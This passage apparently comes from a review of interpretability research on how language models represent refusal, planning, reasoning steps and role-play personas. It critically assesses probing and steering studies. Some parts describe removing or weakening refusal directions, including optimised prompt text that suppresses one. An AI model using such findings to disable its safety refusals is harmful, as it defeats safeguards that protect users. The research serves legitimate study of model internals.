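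Much of the score at the end of the user's turn could come from detecting harmfulness. Half of the requests were harmful, and on a matching set Llama refused all of the harmful requests and about 17 per cent of the harmless ones. With 100 of each, Llama would refuse 117 requests and answer 83 harmless ones. A detector that perfectly identified harmful requests but had no other information about refusal would rank the 100 harmful requests above every answered one, and would tie the 17 refused harmless requests with the answered ones. Its AUC would be (100 + 8.5)/117, or about 0.93. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 0.96. Both probes score above these figures at both positions, so some information about refusal itself seems to be present before the user's turn ends.

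Miao and colleagues also compared requests that differed only in the emotion of an opening statement. For example, the user might express calm in one version and deep distress in the other, then give the same harmless task. Distress raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.2 to 21.4 per cent in Llama and from 6.3 to 22.9 per cent in Qwen. In both models, it also moved activations towards refusal along the probe's direction. The task's harmfulness is unlikely to explain this shift because the task didn't change, but the direction might respond partly to distress.

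### Eleven directions and their styles

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected 11 categories of request that models decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed the difference between the mean activations for 32 such requests and for 32 harmless ones, at one of the last tokens of the prompt. They did this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

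In Gemma, most pairs of directions for different refusal categories had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Directions from fresh samples of the same category had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or missing abilities formed another.

A similarity of about 0.5 does not by itself show that two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Ten of the 11 directions were calculated by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless requests, and subtracting a shared average makes unrelated directions look similar. Suppose two categories had average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless average was (0, 0, 1). The differences would be (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their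 cosine similarity is 0.5, although the three averages are unrelated.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models on 200 harmful and harmless requests, half of which each model had refused beforehand. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90 per cent on both harmful and harmless requests. Most directions did the same in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rate unchanged at about 50 per cent.

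The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control for refusal. However, they chose steering strengths that made most of the models refuse nearly every request, and directions with different effects can look alike once they all push the refusal rate to its maximum. With weaker steering, the directions differed slightly, and the refusal rate approached its maximum more gradually for the non-safety directions.

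The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. The table gives the most common kind of reply to 25 harmful requests under steering, with its share of the replies. "Harm" means the reply called the request harmful or unethical, and "inability" means the model cited its own limits.

| Direction built from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
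| Incomplete requests | Request unclear, 76% | Request unclear, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Questions with no definite answer | Inability, 92% | Harm, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Request unclear, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Help with crimes | Harm, 88% | Harm, 92% | Harm, 100% |

When one request involved stealing money from an old lady, steering a model along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. Every test request was harmful, so a model would naturally have refused by citing harm. The replies about inability and unclear requests must therefore have come largely from the steering. The effect was strong in Gemma and inconsistent in Llama.

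Work with sparse autoencoders suggests that different directions can have similar effects because they are different mixtures of partly shared features. In Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small set of these features appeared across the categories, and a larger set, including features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Adding up the refusal features active on a prompt reproduced the category's direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97.

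### From a direction to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They used optimisation to search directly for directions that control refusal, without relying on average activations. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction does so. Such a region is a cone, made up of all the non-zero combinations

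r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the researchers found cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

A five-dimensional cone need not contain five separate mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation h leaves its extent along r unchanged:

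r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h, because r·v = 0.

But this holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers compute from the altered activation, and their output along r may change. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that they don't all act through the same mechanism.

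All of these searches used the same target replies, so they found several ways to produce one outcome. The researchers also showed that specially optimised text in a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions. Inputs can therefore affect that direction, but this does not show whether ordinary requests do.

Miao and colleagues steered models towards refusal along their probe's direction, and then along only the part of that direction that lies within a subspace spanned by 32 related sparse autoencoder features. In Llama, the full direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 6.8 percentage points, and the part within the subspace raised it by 15.6. In Qwen, the full direction raised it by 2.6 points, the same as a random direction, and the part within the subspace raised it by 5.5. The probe's direction could therefore be improved on, but because both methods steered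 along a single direction, the comparison is weak evidence about how many directions refusal needs.

### How a refusal state can spoil an answer

Most of this work measures the effects of intervening on a model's internal state but leaves out the steps in between. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic's interpretability team, traces some of those steps. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They describe the work as preliminary.

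The stated harmful intent does not appear to have changed which answer Claude represented as true, since a feature that normally marks the correct answer remained more active on the correct option in about 93 per cent of cases. However, the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward to the point where Claude answers no longer reliably attended to it. Because this disruption came before the point where Claude answers, the researchers ruled out the possibility that Claude had selected the correct option as usual and switched at the last moment.

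An attention head gives each earlier token a score and draws most heavily on the tokens that score highest. The score is the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier token. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the score is roughly a sum of contributions from pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢⱼ (contribution of query feature i with key feature j).

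Normally, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for the correct answer and raises the correct option's score. When the prompt states harmful intent, a query feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse-and-redirect" also combines with key features that detect harm, which lowers that score. In other texts, the refuse-and-redirect feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

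In an invented example, the normal pair contributes 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. The competing pair takes 2.5 off the correct option's score and nothing off the other, leaving 0.5 and 1, so the head now favours the wrong answer. In one of the real heads, the competing pair's contribution was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refuse-and-redirect feature lowered attention to whatever looked harmful, which was often the correct option. It barely interacted with the correct-answer feature itself.

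Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which supports the proposal that the feature acts through attention. Weakening one harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than refuse-and-redirect.

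The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared with post-training, though the underlying mechanism may be older. Claude was still outwardly answering, since it picked one of the two options, so a state associated with refusing can affect a reply that contains no refusal. This may not hold for other models, because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the multiple-choice format keeps the refusal signal from forming.

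### Refusing in character

A model playing a character sometimes has to decline a question on that character's behalf. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this with characters such as the wizard Gandalf. Some questions conflicted with the character description in the prompt, such as asking Gandalf about Harry Potter's aunt. Others conflicted only with what the model had learned about the story in training, such as asking how Gandalf had used invisibility spells, which he never did.

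Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.97 out of 2 on questions from another fictional world, but 1.08 on false claims about the character's own story and 0.88 on events the character had not witnessed. Linear probes showed a similar gap. They distinguished ordinary questions from conflicts with the description more accurately than from conflicts with learned knowledge.

The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps of the models' final-layer activations. Questions that conflicted with the description lay apart from ordinary ones, in what they call a rejection region. Most questions that conflicted with learned knowledge overlapped with ordinary ones, in a direct response region. This fits the models' behaviour, but the maps group questions by type rather than by whether the model declined them. A question about Harry Potter also differs in topic from one about Gandalf, so part of the rejection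 region may be a region for off-topic questions.

Liu and colleagues moved activations towards the rejection region only when they already resembled the rejection direction. This raised the average score across four models modestly, from 1.44 to 1.54. More than half of the gain came from Qwen2-7B, which improved from 1.39 to 1.91 on questions from another fictional world. On the questions the models found hardest, about events the character had not witnessed, the average rose only from 0.94 to 1.07.

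### One switch or several related states

The case that a single internal state controls refusal rests mainly on steering experiments, in which pushing a model's activations along many different directions makes it refuse. Similar effects from 11 directions would be expected if there were one refusal state, but also if several states fed into a common final step, so they don't show how many states there are.

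Removing directions is more informative here. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the non-safety categories, which is hard to explain if a single direction controls all refusals. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together affected refusals much more broadly, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal have a substantial component in common.

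A cleaner test holds harmfulness fixed by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, then doing the same with harmless requests. If refusing were a single state, the two comparisons should give nearly the same direction. In Joad and colleagues' data, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.28. Measurement noise explains little of the gap, because repeating each comparison on new samples gave similarities of 0.86 and 0.77. Unrelated directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity below 0.02, so the two do overlap, but much less than expected for a single state. The harmful requests that the model answered might also differ in wording from those it refused, which would lower the similarity.

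The direction from the usual comparison, between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, matched even less well, with a similarity of about 0.10 to the direction that separated refused from answered harmless requests. What researchers call the refusal direction may therefore encode a good deal about harmfulness, at least in this model. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests lie closer to other refused requests at the response-onset position. But the two teams used different models, and a request can move closer to the refused group without moving far along the same direction.

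On balance, these results fit several related states with a shared component better than they fit one switch. Most of the evidence for several states comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion. Larger models might have a simpler arrangement, although Wollschläger and colleagues found that within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

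## Planning and explaining

Planning is a response mode when the model writes out a plan, such as the hero, problem and ending of a bedtime story. People also use the word when a model internally represents something about its coming reply. Before it writes the story, for example, its activations may already indicate that the hero will be a fox. A model could do this kind of planning while answering, refusing or playing a character. An internal state for the planning mode would be as active when the model writes a plan for a holiday as when it writes one for a story about a fox.

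Most experiments on "planning" in language models test whether a model represents properties of its future reply. Research on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, comes closer to testing for internal states that correspond to a mode of response.

### Predicting the reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six properties of a reply before the model had written any of it. They used the activations that produce the reply's first token, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can do more computation themselves than linear probes can.

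| Property of the reply | What the probe predicted | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | Correlation of 0 |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution | Correlation of 0 |
| Character | Which of four animal characters a story features | 25% |
| Final choice | Which of five options the model picks after an analysis | 20% |
| Correctness | Whether the answer to an exam question is right | 50% |
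| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a claim is right | 50% |

In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the probe put every reply in the right order, and the correlation for reasoning steps was 0.82. When the researchers tested the probes on a different dataset for the same task, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. On the other four properties, the probes beat guessing on both familiar and new datasets. Probes on the base version of Qwen2-7B did as well on reasoning steps (0.84) but worse on length (0.57), so post-training may matter more for some properties than others.

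Like the refusal probe in Qwen3-1.7B, these probes could do well by detecting only the first token of the reply. Dong and colleagues therefore told the models to write an analysis first and give their choice at the end, so that the opening words would not reveal it.

This control doesn't rule out that the probes detected properties of the prompt. A request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a capital city, and a hard exam question leads to more wrong answers than an easy one. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, which doesn't use the prompt. Surface features of the prompt could account for much of the probes' advantage, as they did in Merzouk and colleagues' reply-length data.

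The layers where a property is predictable hint at whether it depends on the prompt. Probes could predict whether an answer would be right from almost any layer after the first few, as expected if they were detecting the difficulty of the question. The choice of character and the final choice became most predictable in later layers, which fits better with the model computing them.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies and to name the character they would choose. Their answers were much less accurate than the probes. Models may therefore have information about a coming reply that they can't easily report.

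For the story character and for correctness, the probes' accuracy was high at the start of the reply, dipped in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first outlines the reply, then concentrates on local wording. But they trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model kept the information but represented it differently once it was writing.

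### How general the length signal is

Reply length is easy to measure, so it allows more demanding tests. Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of a reply remained, then tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on. A probe succeeded only if it beat the best constant guess for the new dataset.

Probes trained on ordinary questions and problems succeeded in 29 of 44 such tests. Probes trained on artificial counting tasks, such as counting down from 250 to 0, succeeded in 2 of 28, both on another counting task. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting upwards predicted the remaining length of replies to exam questions with an average error of 229 tokens, compared with 172 for a constant guess. A probe trained on long reasoning problems reduced that error to 133, but did much worse than a constant guess on school maths. The models seem to represent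 length in a way that partly carries over between tasks, but a universal counter would have transferred better.

The estimate can also rise partway through a reply. In Qwen3-4B's solutions to school maths problems, the token "Wait" appeared 55 times, usually when the model was about to reconsider. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The model may represent the extra work ahead, or the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever it detected the word "Wait". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

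Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction at layer 24. Its maths solutions averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with the strongest steering towards shorter replies and 283 with the strongest towards longer ones. They chose this layer and range of steering strengths after looking at the results. At layers 8 and 16, stronger steering often produced unnatural text or replies that ran to the length limit. They did not test random directions for comparison or check whether the steered solutions were still correct.

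Even if steering reliably changed the length of replies, that would not show that the model plans their length. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping after each token. Its replies will average 1/0.005 = 200 tokens. If steering lowers the chance to 0.4 per cent, the average rises to 250, although nothing in the model represents either number. Similarly, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified directions in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that predicted how many tokens the model would spend on reasoning. Steering along them affected the score of the token that ends the reasoning far more than the scores of other tokens.

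### Why the words are harder to predict

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether probes can also predict the words a model will write in ordinary text. They had large Qwen, Gemma and Llama models continue 1,200 passages from a general collection of documents, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of positions ahead. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better at any layer than a baseline based only on how common each token was.

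The limit may not be exactly eight tokens. The probe was probably trained on about 100,000 positions, fewer than the 152,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, and one trained on more data might detect weaker signals further ahead. But the steady decline suggests that models don't generally have the next sentence ready before they write it.

This is compatible with the results on length and content. Ma and Rui always took the model's most probable next token, so the text so far fully determined the eighth token ahead. But computing that token takes seven more passes through the network, each using the token from the previous pass, and an activation contains only what the model has computed up to that point. The model can estimate length roughly without knowing the exact words. If a question calls for a three-step solution, the model can represent "about 150 tokens" whether the fourth sentence begins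 with "So" or "Therefore".

The probes for length are also imprecise. Their typical error on Llama-3.1-8B's maths solutions is small enough that they can still tell a short solution from a long one, but predicting a particular word leaves no such room for error.

### Looking ahead to a rhyme

A model may represent a later word in advance when the text strongly constrains what that word can be. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second, which in one example ended in "night". The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the earlier probes had predicted ordinary text that far ahead.

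Probes at the line break also did better than probes on the first token of the new line, and the gap tended to grow with model size. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap.

However, the prompt already contains the word "fright", so attention may copy its sound to the line break without the model using that copy to choose a rhyme. To check this, Ma and Rui ran a second prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear", and copied its activation at the line break into the first prompt. If the model uses that activation to choose its rhyme, it should now rhyme with "fear".

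When the researchers made the swap at layer 33 in Gemma 3 27B, 63 per cent of the new lines rhymed with the substituted word. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent. In the other 13 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the swap had little or no effect. Swapping the activation at the rhyming word itself worked in most of them, with peak success rates of 74 per cent in Qwen3-32B and 86 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models seem to use the activation at "fright" when they produce the rhyme, although a probe can detect the rhyme at the line break.

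Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried redirected the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, while changing random sets of heads never did. This is good evidence that this model represents its rhyme in advance and uses that representation. No comparable test exists for the properties that Dong and colleagues predicted, so we don't know which of them the models use.

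### Directions for steps within reasoning

None of these experiments looked for a state that indicates the model is planning. This question is easier to study in reasoning models because they write out different kinds of steps, such as working something out, expressing doubt or changing approach. Each step is a little like a brief response mode within a longer reply.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They collected the models' reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label each part as one of six kinds of step. For each kind, they averaged the activations over the labelled parts, including the token before each part, and subtracted the overall average.

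The researchers then steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding the direction for backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another, increased the share of the reasoning spent on backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The directions for expressing uncertainty and testing examples worked the same way. In one case, they added the direction for recalling facts while a model calculated the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. The model then spent more of its reasoning on facts about card decks and combinations.

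Steering can therefore change which step these models take. The directions for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, which makes sense because models often express doubt before they change approach. None of the six labels covered planning. The closest one covered restating the task and giving initial thoughts, and the researchers left it out of the steering experiments because it normally occurs only once, at the start.

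The directions might also partly represent the wording of a step, since the averages included the step's own tokens. A backtracking direction could work by making the model write "Wait", which a change of approach naturally follows. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, reduced this problem by using activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The resulting direction did not directly raise the score of "wait". Adding it still made the reasoning model, a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, write "wait" or "hmm" more often, which was the paper's measure of backtracking. Adding random noise also increased these words, but by less.

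A direction built from the base model's activations on the same reasoning had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the direction from the reasoning model, and it induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model seems to represent something relevant to backtracking that only the reasoning model uses as a trigger.

The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. Activations were high along it in many ordinary parts of the reasoning, and sometimes were not when the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. It can make the model more likely to backtrack without representing that the model is backtracking.

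### What reasoning training adds

If base models already have states for reasoning steps, training might mostly teach them when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used small sparse autoencoders, trained on the average activation of each sentence, to sort the reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step. They then trained one steering direction per kind for the base model.

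In the test, the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step to steer towards. The researchers measured success by how much of the accuracy gap between the models this closed:

recovered share = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On school maths, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent alone and 95.5 per cent with steering, while its reasoning version scored 97.2 per cent. Steering therefore closed 26 points of the 27.7-point gap, or about 94 per cent. On a harder set of problems, it closed 60 per cent of the gap.

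Recovery averaged about 76 per cent for the four reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, and about 11 per cent for the five whose training included imitating examples of reasoning. Imitation may teach a model kinds of step that its base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find the right directions in those base models. The base and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the pair that Ward and colleagues used, were among those with almost no recovery, which is consistent with Ward and colleagues' failure to make the base model backtrack.

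For two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step recovered 20 to 28 per cent, so the choice of step matters. Random directions made the base model worse than it was without steering. But these experiments measured whether the final answers were right, without checking that steering towards a step such as verification made the model verify something. The evidence about the steps themselves is therefore indirect, and the directions had also been trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens.

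### Thinking and direct answering

Some models let the user choose between a thinking mode, with long reasoning before the answer, and a direct mode, but the models don't separate the two cleanly. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63 per cent of a set of competition maths problems in thinking mode, using 11,394 tokens on average. In direct mode it solved 24 per cent and still used 4,062 tokens. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the direct mode of such models as "a softened form of thinking". It found that direct-mode replies were longer and showed more signs of reflection than those of ordinary chat models.

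A label based on the user's setting may not match what the model does. The setting also appears in the prompt as a control token, so a probe could distinguish the two modes perfectly by detecting that token.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking with direct answering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, forcing direct answers by leaving the space for reasoning empty. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each mode and found that thinking activated a few features strongly, while direct answering spread activity more evenly across features. This comparison is hard to interpret because two separately trained autoencoders would have different features anyway, and the researchers also trained them with different settings.

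Cheng and colleagues' interventions did not reveal a switch between the modes either. When they suppressed the three most active thinking features, the model's mathematical formatting deteriorated. Suppressing one of them made the reasoning longer and more repetitive. The researchers had chosen these features for their overall activity, so the features may serve general functions that thinking depends on without determining whether the model thinks.

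*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for a trigger. The team looked for sparse autoencoder features that differed between prompts asking for a direct answer and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, and kept those that had a useful effect when strengthened. They then steered six models with one or a few of these features at only the first step of the reply. The table shows accuracy on school maths for three of the models.

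| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered by difference of means | Direct prompt, steered by features | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% | 78.1% |

Steering with features made the models reason in their replies. This worked on Qwen even when the prompt contained its control token for direct answering. Llama's average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 when it was given a step-by-step prompt. The features were most active at the start of a reply and faded quickly, so they may help start the reasoning without representing it throughout.

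Suppressing the features did not reverse the effect. He and colleagues suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B while the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on school maths fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, but the average reply grew slightly longer, from 421 tokens to 479. If the features controlled the choice of mode, the model should have gone back to short, direct answers. The features matter for solving these problems, but the model can stay in something that looks like the thinking mode without them.

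The search also found partly different features for different tasks. When the researchers repeated it on three datasets, any two of the lists of 25 features had only 4 to 11 in common. Some features still worked on datasets other than the one used to find them. One feature found with difficult science questions improved answers to school maths and logic problems, though not to the science questions.

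### Is there an explaining state?

There is very little evidence that models have a distinct internal state for explaining. The most relevant result comes from the same study, in which He and colleagues measured their reasoning feature in Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with differently worded prompts. Asking the model to "explain how" activated the feature, as did asking it to think or to solve the problem carefully. Asking it to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without reasoning, activated the feature less than asking for a direct answer.

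The feature therefore tracks more than the style of an explanation. But it doesn't distinguish explaining from reasoning, since a model that explains how to solve a maths problem usually solves it along the way. These measurements cover only one feature in one model on one kind of task, and they don't show whether the model has a separate explaining state elsewhere.

A proper test would have to separate explaining from both reasoning and reply length. One way is to vary whether the reply gives reasons and whether the model has to work out the answer, while keeping the subject and length the same.

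| | The prompt supplies the answer | The model has to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reply gives reasons | Says why ice floats | Solves a problem and justifies each step |
| The reply gives no reasons | Describes floating ice | Solves a problem and only lists the calculations |

Researchers could train a probe on the left-hand column, where the model has nothing to solve, and test it on the right-hand column. If the probe detected explaining, it should also distinguish the justified solutions from the bare calculations. It would have to work on subjects absent from its training data and do better than a probe that used only the text of the prompt, because prompts containing "why" are easy to recognise.

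A probe's labels should come from the replies themselves. Sahoo and colleagues tested a probe that was perfectly accurate, but the labels it had learned barely described what the model was doing. When they compared Qwen3-14B's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, it matched the intended kind only 42.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance.

The last part of the test would be to steer the model while it describes floating ice. Adding the direction should make the model say why ice floats, and removing it when the model is asked for an explanation should leave a description. Random directions of the same size should do neither. The researchers would also need to compare the results with steering along a length direction and with He and colleagues' reasoning feature. If either turned descriptions into explanations just as well, there would be little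 reason to say that the model has a separate state for explaining.

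## Playing a character and telling a story

A user can ask a model to play a sea captain, or to write a story in which a sea captain speaks. The captain's lines may be much the same in both cases, but the model might internally represent the speaker either as the captain or as the Assistant imitating one.

The Assistant may itself be a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a model playing the captain might have swapped one character for another, or it might be simulating an Assistant who is acting. Philosophers also disagree about what taking on a persona means. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes the views that the model has the character's mental states, that it simulates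 the character, and that it only generates a fiction about one. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) object that it is unclear what the different role-play views predict.

Researchers can still test the narrower question of whether internal features associated with the Assistant stay active when the model is in character. If a role replaces the Assistant, these features should become inactive. If the Assistant is still there in some form, at least some of them should stay active.

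### Three settings in Gemma

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model from Google with 34 layers. They used existing sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features, and compared three settings. In the Assistant setting, the model replied to the user. In the Roleplay setting, an instruction before the user's message told it to be one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog named Poppy. In the Story setting, the user asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

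The researchers expected emotional messages to bring out the differences between speakers. They took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each one to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, the user or a third person. This gave 7,500 Assistant samples and four times as many Roleplay samples (30,000). Stories about 200 everyday concepts, with 25 emotions each, added another 5,000, for a total of 42,500. Each sample included the first 50 tokens of the reply.

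They recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22, at two groups of tokens. The first group was the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, the last of which is the response-onset position. The second was the word "you" in the user's message and the word "I" in the reply. The model may have written part of the reply before "I", so features there can respond to that text as well as to the prompt.

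Between 11,000 and 32,000 features per layer were active at these tokens. The researchers cut them down in four steps:

1. They removed features that were active in too few samples, with a cut-off of 40 per cent for the tokens between turns and 60 per cent for the pronouns.
2. They removed features that were about equally active for the Assistant, each of the four characters and stories.
3. They reworded the prompts and removed features that stopped responding. "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as", and the story request became "Tell a story" or only an opening for the model to continue. They did not apply this step to the pronouns.
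4. They steered the model with each remaining feature and kept those with a consistent effect.

This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers. The third step matters because every Roleplay prompt began with "You are", and a feature that only detected those words would otherwise look like a feature for role-play. Rewording the prompts doesn't rule out a feature that detects any instruction to play a role, since every version still contained one. The researchers had a stricter control for stories, in which the prompt gave an opening to continue and didn't ask for a story. They kept the story features that failed only this control but analysed them separately. These features made up about 60 per cent of those found only in stories, so much of what distinguishes the Story setting seems to concern starting a story.

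### What the features do when steered

Danilov and colleagues tested what each feature does by adding or subtracting twice its peak activation at every token while the model answered 12 test prompts. Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared the steered replies with unsteered ones and described the change. Its judgements of whether a reply showed the effect matched a human annotator's 92 per cent of the time. Most of the features with a clear effect fell into four classes.

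| Class | Effect of adding the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid and literary text | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A different register, such as childlike or formal | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | A recurring subject, such as dogs or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | The Assistant's habits, identity or commentary | 8 | 5 | 2 |

One test prompt cast the model as Lyra, an elven archivist. Adding a feature for childlike tone gave Lyra a robe covered in "tiny little pictures of books and stars", and adding a feature for body parts made her an archivist of the "Upper Torse". Adding an Assistant-inducing feature made the model stop speaking as Lyra and discuss the role instead, beginning with "the assumption that you are Lyra".

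The Assistant-inducing features fell into three groups. Four of them, all at layer 9, produced this kind of commentary on the task. Three of the four did so even after the character had replied once, so they weren't just disrupting the initial instruction. Six others gave characters the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or comforting the user. The remaining five changed how a speaker described its nature, for example by making it call itself an AI.

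The researchers also steered with 50 random directions at each layer, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the same test for a consistent effect, so passing it is not much evidence that a feature is meaningful. But no random direction induced the Assistant. About 7 per cent of the real features at layer 9 did, and at that rate two or three of the 36 random directions should have too. At the deeper layers, Assistant-inducing features are so rare that finding none among the random directions is little evidence that they differ from real features.

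### What characters share with the Assistant

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. The table shows how many features each pair of settings shared. It excludes features most active on the user's "you", which has no equivalent in a story request.

| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
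|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

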